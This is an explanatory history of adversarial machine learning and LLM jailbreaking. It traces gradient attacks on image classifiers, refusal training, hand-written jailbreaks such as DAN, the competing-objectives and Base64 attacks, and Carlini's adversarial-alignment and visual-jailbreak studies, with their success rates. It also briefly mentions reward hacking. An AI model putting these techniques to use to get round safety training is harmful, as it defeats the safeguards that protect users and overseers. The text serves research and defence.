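# Jailbreaking aligned chatbots: how adversarial machine learning met alignment research

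## 2013 to 2022: Adversarial images, refusal training and two separate fields

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an AI model to produce something its training or safeguards should prevent. The word became common for chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and users began to trade prompts that got round its refusals. Many of the researchers who studied these jailbreaks came from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. They had spent the previous decade mostly on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". They presented their results on chatbots as tests of alignment, which means making an AI system act on the goals and values its developers intend. Papers about chatbots often use the word more narrowly, to mean that the model should be "helpful and harmless".

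The two fields had developed separately. Adversarial machine learning came out of computer security, and its researchers assumed an attacker, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. Alignment researchers worried mainly about misalignment, meaning harm from a model's own aims or dispositions, which can occur without an attacker. Misuse, meaning harm that a user seeks with a model's help, became a pressing concern for both fields once chatbots could answer dangerous questions.

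### Inputs built to mislead a classifier

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network labelled examples and measures its error with a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, and shifts the input in the direction that raises the loss. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who broke many of the defences described below, concluded in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that anyone who can train a model can attack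 it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The term now covers any input designed to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. The researchers looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make the network give it a label of their choosing, and they found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches, though the pictures looked unchanged to a human eye.

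Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise until they were hardly readable, a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero. The changes also worked on networks they were not designed to fool, which researchers call transfer. Transfer was uneven from the start. Digits altered to fool one small network caused 20% errors in a second network of a different size, where stronger random noise caused none, but digits altered to fool the second network caused under 7% errors in the first.

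A second group, working in computer security, reached the same conclusion. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in them. Deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Adding five to ten got a malicious file past a simple linear detector almost every time. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by collecting 100 files, noting how the detector labelled them, and training a substitute to attack instead.

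Two things in the PDF study mattered later. First, Biggio and colleagues specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in advance, which is the core of what security researchers call a threat model. Second, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other detectors, because the network's output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Once the attackers added a term that drew the malicious file towards regions with many legitimate files, the search succeeded. Many defences in the 2018 conference proceedings had the same false appearance of strength.

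### The gradient step and the arithmetic of small changes

The search that Szegedy's group used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only its direction at each pixel, up or down. Every pixel therefore moves by exactly ε, a small number that the attacker chooses in advance. The usual limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

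Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the stronger, repeated version the standard. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point near the image and takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection operator Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The group restarted this search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses fell within a narrow range. They took that as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses.

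Goodfellow and colleagues argued that imperceptible changes can have such large effects because the inputs have many dimensions. For example, consider a classifier whose 10,000 inputs are the pixels of a 100 by 100 greyscale picture, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total score s into a probability of "cat" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a picture has a score of 2, which means 88% confidence that it shows a cat. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01.

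He darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so all 10,000 together lower it by 5, from 2 to −3, and the confidence falls from 88% to 5%. If he makes changes of the same size in random directions, most of them cancel. Their typical sum grows only with the square root of their number, so the score moves by about 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 and the confidence changes by less than a percentage point. To shift the score by 5 with random changes, he would need to change each pixel by about 5, which is five times the entire range from black to white.

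In general, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Goodfellow's group concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. That explanation has not held up well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements along the path from an image to its fast-gradient counterpart. The linear explanation predicts that the network's response will follow a straight line along this path, but the response bent more often there than in random directions. The arithmetic of many small aligned changes is still correct for linear classifiers and shows why random testing is a poor guide to the worst case, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

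*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that, when added to photographs, causes a network to misclassify most of them. The same pattern also works on other networks. It is called "universal" because it does not depend on the picture, and chatbot researchers later borrowed the word.

### Defences published and broken

Researchers responded by proposing many defences, and other researchers, often the same few, broke them. Three evaluations mark the stages of this exchange: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

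| Evaluation | Defences examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 methods for detecting adversarial images | all 10 evaded |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences from the conference ICLR 2018 | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences from three leading conferences | all 13 circumvented |

The ten methods of 2017 tried to detect and reject adversarial images. One gave the classifier an eleventh category, "adversarial", alongside the ten handwritten digits, and trained it on attacked images. It flagged 98.5% of new attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the defended network directly, searching for changes that would fool it while also avoiding the eleventh category. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular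 defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against adaptive attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Most of the defences of 2018 had the same flaw, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defences stopped gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, but they did not remove the adversarial examples. One defence, which Goodfellow helped to develop from his own idea that networks are too linear, turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, like mercury rising in a thermometer. This step has no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network unchanged to get its output, then used a smooth approximation of the step to compute the gradient. Under this attack, the defence kept no accuracy when used on its own. Against defences that randomly altered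 the image before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

By 2020 nearly all defence papers tested against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and close to zero in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from this period and broke every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the defenders had used in their own tests. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack that beat someone else's defence without rethinking it for their own. The group needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, which is a problem for any benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. When they sent their results to the defenders, every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

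### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks found against it so that it resists them, was the main defense that held up and one of the oldest. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical in 2014 because their one-step attack needed little enough computation to repeat throughout training. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

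The weakness lay in the words "that attack". A network trained only on single large steps can learn to handle those and remain defenceless against projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues therefore wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ to each training image that raises the loss most within the limit. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Training alternates between the two. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A comparable network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues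 attacked the Mądry defence and measured 47% accuracy, about what Mądry and colleagues had reported. They found no sign that the defence hid its gradients.

But small networks trained this way sometimes failed to learn the task and assigned every image to the same category. The procedure is slow because every training step includes an attack. It also gives only limited protection against attacks with a different kind of limit, such as one on the total size of the change, which lets some pixels change more than any did in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* still ended with the hope that robust networks "may be within current reach".

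### The rules of 2019 and the CIFAR-10 record

After many defences had failed, a group of attackers and defenders published guidelines for testing them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asked every defender to begin with a threat model, because without one no experiment could prove the defence wrong. The defender should state whether the attacker has white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights, or black-box access, meaning sight only of its inputs and outputs. The defender should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century, and may keep secret only something easily replaced, such as a key. Attackers, in turn, could claim to have broken a defence only if their attack stayed within the limits the defender had stated.

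The advice centred on adaptive attacks, in which researchers who have built a defence should try as hard as they can to defeat it. Athalye and colleagues had already listed warning signs that an evaluation is too weak. If a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one, or a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the gradient is probably misleading. If an attack still fails with no limit on how much it can change the picture, the attack is at fault, because it could have erased the picture by turning it a uniform grey.

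Carlini and colleagues also argued that adversarial testing is useful even when no criminals are involved. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. If a determined adversary with full knowledge of the system cannot make it fail, that is much better evidence that it will not fail by chance. This argument from computer security is close to the concerns of alignment researchers, and it reappeared after 2022. Carlini and colleagues conceded that small pixel changes are a poor picture of real threats, but they defended studying them on the grounds that a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones.

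To compare defenses, researchers needed a standard attack. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks where the fixed set seemed too lenient. In the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, with the limit of 8/255 per pixel, a network with ordinary training gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% under attack. The Mądry network scores 44.04% under attack. The best entry of late 2020 reached about 66%, a gain of some 22 points in three years. The top entry, from 2024, scores 73.71%, a gain of about 8 more points in three and a half years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it as first.

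Fixed attacks overstate how robust some models in the ranking are. One model, which adds an extra step to the leading network, scored 75.28% on the standard test but 73.10% against an attack tailored to it, so the ranking places it second.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the record network on 300 million synthetic pictures, as they report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To estimate how much more computing power would help, they trained networks of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. They predict that robustness climbs slowly and levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. They also showed the attacked pictures to people, who agreed with the original labels only about 90% of the time, because the attack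 had changed what the other pictures appeared to show. A flaw in the test therefore explains part of the gap to 100%, but not the roughly sixteen points between the record of 74% and 90%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that is scalable, provably robust and effective in practice, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still consider robustness to small pixel changes largely unsolved. In his 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini said that an attacker can expect to succeed about one time in two against a machine-learning defence, compared with one in 2¹²⁸ against a good cipher. By 2022, according to his *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences, though the field had learned how to test them well. He soon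 presented this record to alignment researchers as a warning.

### Language models and refusal training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list that may run to a hundred thousand entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each entry on the list a probability of coming next. Training on a huge body of text lowers the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as one can brighten a pixel, so an attack on text has to search among whole-token substitutions.

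A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If someone types a request for help with a crime, a plausible continuation may well provide that help. Developers changed this behaviour by training models on human feedback, a method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote model answers to sample requests, and the group trained the language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. The group used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ converts a number to a probability, as in the cat example.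 Finally, the group used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour at the start of this stage.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce the kinds of replies people prefer. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI, collected two sets of comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked which of two replies was worse. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and too much weight on harmlessness made the model evasive about innocent questions. This work was the origin of refusal training, a form of fine-tuning (further training after the main run)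 that teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests. Refusal training makes the model likely to refuse a forbidden request, but it does not remove what the model's weights already encode about the subject.

A jailbreak, in these terms, is an input that makes some other continuation likely. Researchers call a jailbreak universal when one method works on a wide range of forbidden requests, much as one faint pattern could make an image classifier mislabel most photographs. Prompt injection is a different attack, because the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interest.

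The threat model is also harder to specify for chatbots than for image classifiers. A researcher can define an image attack in one sentence, for example by saying that the attacker knows all the weights, can change each pixel by at most 8/255, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A chatbot user can type anything, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition against which to measure success.

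### Links before ChatGPT

Some alignment researchers had taken robustness seriously for years, usually as one concern among several. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, did much to make the subject respectable among machine-learning researchers. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour from badly designed systems. One of its five problems was robustness to distributional shift, or how a system should behave when the world differs from its training data. Deliberate attack was not among the five, though the paper listed security as a related topic. It discussed adversarial examples under reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The paper noted that if a neural network does the scoring, it may have adversarial examples of its own, and a system optimising for high scores could find them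 without any outside attacker. Learning from human feedback has exactly this structure, and the penalty for drifting is partly a precaution against this problem.

A system that performs well on average may still fail catastrophically on a rare input. In a 2018 essay, *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, named three approaches to this problem: adversarial training, interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) and formal verification.

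*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was a joint product of the two communities. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Carlini, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI, and Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written the 2016 paper. It divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, with robustness covering both rare extreme events and deliberate attacks. It urged researchers to go beyond invisible pixel changes and study attacks that people can see and that defenders have not foreseen. Even so, it placed adversarial robustness and alignment under separate headings, and nothing in that scheme would have led a reader to treat a successful attack as a failure of alignment.

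The most direct attempt to use adversarial training for alignment came from Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested whether the method could make failures rare enough to trust a system whose single mistake would be a disaster. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for disaster. One language model proposed continuations of short stories, and a second model, a classifier, rejected any in which somebody came to harm. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that described an injury but got past it, some by hand and some with a tool that showed which words influenced the classifier most and suggested replacements. The group then trained the classifier on the successful passages and had the contractors try again.

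Even before the adversarial rounds, setting the filter to a cautious threshold cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary stories, close to the smallest rate the group could measure. The gain was more modest against people trying to beat the filter. After adversarial training, a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13, and a contractor without the tool needed 44, up from 20.

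Redwood's project used Mądry's contest between attacker and trainer, but with text instead of images. People searched for the passages that fooled the system, because no formula defined which passages an attacker was allowed to use. The researchers measured success by how long an attacker had to spend, since there was no fixed set of attacks on which to compute an accuracy. In a retrospective in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, they wrote that they had aimed for a system that never, as far as they could tell, let through a passage describing an injury, and that they had not achieved it.

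## November 2022 to June 2023: From hand-written jailbreaks to the first adversarial tests of alignment

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned in the launch announcement that the model, though trained to refuse harmful requests, would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that a separate filter would miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. Users found ways round the refusals within a day. Scott Alexander, who had written about Redwood's story filter a month earlier, described ChatGPT on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as the same experiment on a global scale.

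### Jailbreaks written by hand

Most early jailbreaks embedded the forbidden request in another task or a made-up scenario. A user might ask for a poem or dialogue that contained the answer, tell the chatbot it had entered a special mode, or give it a character to play. The best-known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student used it to get ChatGPT's "thoughts" on Hitler, although the chatbot normally declined to give opinions about him.

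Some people collected these prompts as a hobby. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, opened Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked. He said that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a game (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

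Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from Albert's site into three overlapping types. About 97% used pretending, which places the request inside a game, a story or an experiment. Some 18% invoked a privileged mode in which the rules supposedly did not apply, and 6% disguised the task as another one, such as translation. The researchers then combined each prompt with 40 forbidden questions and tried every combination five times on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged the responses to all 31,200 queries by hand. GPT-4 resisted the prompts better than GPT-3.5, but neither model resisted them reliably.

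A larger collection by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, covers the first thirteen months. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, shared by 803 user accounts. Nearly four in five accounts shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

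All this activity gave researchers little to build on. In the first week of December 2022, *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features*, an early attempt to check the claims, tried the circulating tricks on one request, how to hotwire a car. One short prompt had worked on 4 December but failed a day later, though a longer version of the same idea still worked. The author could not reproduce another trick at all. A third, stating something false so that the chatbot would correct it, added nothing, because a direct question produced the same information.

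Each of these results has several possible explanations. OpenAI could change the model without telling anyone, and its output was partly random, so a prompt could fail on one attempt and work on the next. People posted their successes but seldom counted their failures. Few first tried the request without the jailbreak, which was the only way to know whether the jailbreak made a difference.

OpenAI also paid people to try to get round GPT-4's intended behaviour and used the results in training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this improved robustness without fully solving the problem. On the company's own collection of requests for disallowed content, GPT-4 responded 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure gives little idea of what a persistent user could obtain. An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 likewise blocked many known jailbreaks without removing the weakness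 behind them. Shen and colleagues found that, after the update, more than 70% of the jailbreaks they had collected worked less than a tenth of the time. But the most effective ones still succeeded 48% of the time, and this rose to 86% when the researchers altered a tenth of the words.

In his 2023 talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini asked whether the hobbyists had already done the work he was about to present. He answered that "the science" and "the adversary" were missing.

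### Two ways for refusal training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why so many different prompts worked, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already worked in both adversarial machine learning and alignment research.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal how a film ends. A user asks for the ending and also asks the chatbot to open its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The second request is innocent, and training has penalised the model for refusing innocent requests, so it complies. In ordinary text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is now the ending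 of the film.

Mismatched generalization arises because the first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. For example, the user might write the question about the film in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. A large model can read and answer the message because its training text from the internet included enough Base64. Refusal training probably included none, so the model never learned to refuse requests written that way.

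To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues built 30 jailbreak methods, most of them from the two principles, and tried them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used, or adapted, for red teaming, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. The attackers had black-box access through an ordinary chat. The researchers labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers.

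| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Leading role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several simple methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The results held up on 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks. The same combination succeeded on 93% of these requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one of the three strongest methods succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

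Two comparisons test the explanation. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the number of requests that GPT-4 answered fell from seven of the 32 to two. When they reversed the rules about wording, so that the prompt encouraged an apology, it fell from eight to none. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, as the theory predicts, though the numbers are small. On-topic answers counted even if they were wrong or useless, so the table shows how often refusals failed but doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do.

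Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The model even refused a harmless control question when it came in a role-play prompt. Other methods still got answers to all 32 requests. The training had protected against the known type of attack and little else, much as a network trained on attacks that take a single large gradient step could remain defenceless against attacks that take many small ones.

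Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem. Competition between objectives is part of the training procedure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier behavior, which pushes it to keep continuing text even while it learns to refuse. Mismatched generalization may get worse with size, because a larger model acquires more skills that refusal training has not covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the OpenAI models, usually gave a muddled reply to Base64 requests because it could not read them, while GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third of the time.

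The same reasoning applies to filters, because a program that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a dangerous question written in it. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

They acknowledged that they had confirmed their account only indirectly, because they could not see the weights or training data of the two main models. Their strongest attacks also exploited both failure modes at once, so the attacks' success shows that the two ideas are useful for designing jailbreaks but is weaker evidence that each is a separate cause. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement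 Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

### Adversarial alignment

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), several of whom had long worked on adversarial examples for images, explicitly connected adversarial machine learning with alignment research in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They defined "aligned" narrowly, as helpful and harmless, and asked how far a model stays aligned when a user constructs the worst possible input for it. They called evaluating aligned models on such inputs "adversarial alignment".

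The paper described two threat models, jailbreaks by users and prompt injection by third parties, but Carlini and colleagues set both aside for most of the work. They wanted to measure worst-case behaviour, so any permitted input that produced the forbidden output counted, whether or not a real attacker would use it. The attack text did not need to be hidden or even make sense. They compared this to testing a self-driving car in the worst conditions one can devise, even if nobody is expected to try to make it crash. Carlini and others had made the same argument for adversarial testing in their 2019 guidelines, and the paper applied it to alignment.

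Testing a chatbot's worst-case behavior requires a definition of failure that a computer can check. The group chose toxic language and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a particular offensive word or phrase. They admitted that this was crude. For example, the test counted an attack as successful when Vicuna, an open chatbot, swore at the user and then explained that it was joking and had been programmed to be polite. But nobody had to judge each reply, and errors of this kind could only make the attacks look stronger than they were.

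A second problem was to find something for the attack to optimise. An image classifier gives one label, but a chatbot writes a long reply, and countless different replies would count as toxic. Checking a complete reply means generating all of it and then tracing the gradient back through every step. Carlini and colleagues aimed only at the first few tokens. They chose a harmful opening t, made up of tokens t₁ to tₖ, and looked for an input X that minimised

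L(X) = −[ log p(t₁ | X) + log p(t₂ | X, t₁) + … + log p(tₖ | X, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) ]

Each term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the next token of the opening, given the tokens before it. The program can compute all the terms in a single pass. The loss is the same one that developers use in training.

The search only had to make the opening of a harmful reply likely, because the group found that a model that began with harmful text tended to continue with it without further interference. The agreeable opening in *Jailbroken* exploits the same tendency, but there the user requests the opening in plain language instead of searching for any input that makes it likely.

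### Why the text attacks failed

The group tested two existing text-search methods, ARCA and GBDA, which both use gradients to choose tokens. ARCA replaces tokens one position at a time, while GBDA adjusts probabilities over tokens and then samples from them. The attacker could insert 30 tokens into a conversation, before or after the user's question, but could not change the marker that opens the chatbot's turn. In earlier studies, the attacker had often controlled the words immediately before the model's output, which makes an attack much easier.

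Carlini and colleagues attacked three models. GPT-2 was an older language model with no training for chat or alignment. Their version of LLaMA could chat, but nobody had tried to align it. Vicuna was a descendant of LLaMA that developers had fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and it had picked up the habit of refusing. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Model | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, before | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after |
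|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The best available attack worked on Vicuna at most 8% of the time, but this may have reflected a weak attack rather than effective alignment. When the attack text came before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA, which had no alignment training. Many earlier image defences had also seemed robust only because they were tested with poor attacks.

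To find out which explanation was right, the group built a test they knew could be solved. They took a short piece of text for which the next token is nearly always the same. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". They then placed up to a million different token sequences in front of the text and recorded what came next. Very occasionally the model wrote something else, such as a closing bracket, which it might do if the preceding words suggested that the name was in square brackets. When only about one sequence in a million produced such a token, the researchers made it the target and tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced it.

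The researchers used brute force to construct these puzzles, so brute force can solve all of them. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. When a search misses roughly nine out of ten solutions known to exist, its failure does not show that no solution exists, so Vicuna's low numbers were not evidence that it was robust.

The group ran the control only on GPT-2 because brute force takes so much computation. They argued that attacks too weak for an easy target were unlikely to do better on a hard one. A second limit is that the puzzles were harder than the original task, at least on GPT-2. ARCA had made that model produce toxic text in up to 84% of attempts, while the puzzles deliberately used very rare outputs. The experiment therefore removed the evidence for Vicuna's robustness, but it did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable,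 which would require a successful attack.

### Why pixels are easier than words

By 2023 some chatbots accepted pictures as well as text. GPT-4's version was not yet publicly available, so Carlini and colleagues used open systems with a similar design. A language model looks up each token of text in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. In these open systems, a network called the vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and another component converts those into the same form as the embeddings. The language model then receives the picture as a series of such lists, as it would a short passage of text.

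Every step from the pixels to the loss is therefore smooth, and the attacker can compute how a slight change to any pixel would alter the probability of the harmful opening. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, works here almost unmodified. With text, the gradient may show that a slightly different embedding would help, but usually no token has that embedding. The nearest token may be some distance away and have a quite different effect, so the attacker loses most of the gradient's guidance.

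The group started from pictures of random noise and tested four systems: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, an open project unconnected with OpenAI's model. The attack succeeded every time on all four. The changes to the pictures were small, although the group had set no effective limit on their size. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, on average between a fifth and a third the size of those the other systems needed. The paper describes the difference as tenfold, but its own averages do not support that figure. One system that had politely declined to insult a neighbour wrote a stream of abuse when given an altered picture.

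These were small models, and their harmful output was mostly offensive language. When one of them agreed to explain how to get away with murder, the researchers judged its advice poor. They attributed this to the model's lack of competence and warned that a better model might give more dangerous answers.

On this basis, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that an improved text attack would be able to produce harmful output from an aligned text-only model. The image attacks had shown that some embeddings make a language model misbehave, and the puzzles had shown that existing text attacks missed valid solutions. They called this a conjecture because the evidence was not conclusive, since an image can produce embeddings that no sequence of words would. The conjecture was confirmed the following month.

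The paper also explained why anyone worried about advanced AI should care. It cited Stuart Russell, Richard Ngo and Joseph Carlsmith, among others, for the view that sufficiently advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. If that view is right, the group wrote, an attack that makes such a model misaligned even once would be devastating. The group did not endorse this view, and added that current models already posed ordinary security risks. In his talk, Carlini cited the public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" as a reason to care about the work. The argument treats a model tricked by a user and a model with bad aims of its own as versions of the same failure, which alignment researchers soon disputed.

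### One picture for many requests

Slightly earlier the same month, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar result in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They wanted a single picture that would make a model comply with many different requests it would otherwise refuse. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and used projected gradient descent to find a picture that made the model likely to write them. Then they gave the model the same picture with requests unrelated to those sentences.

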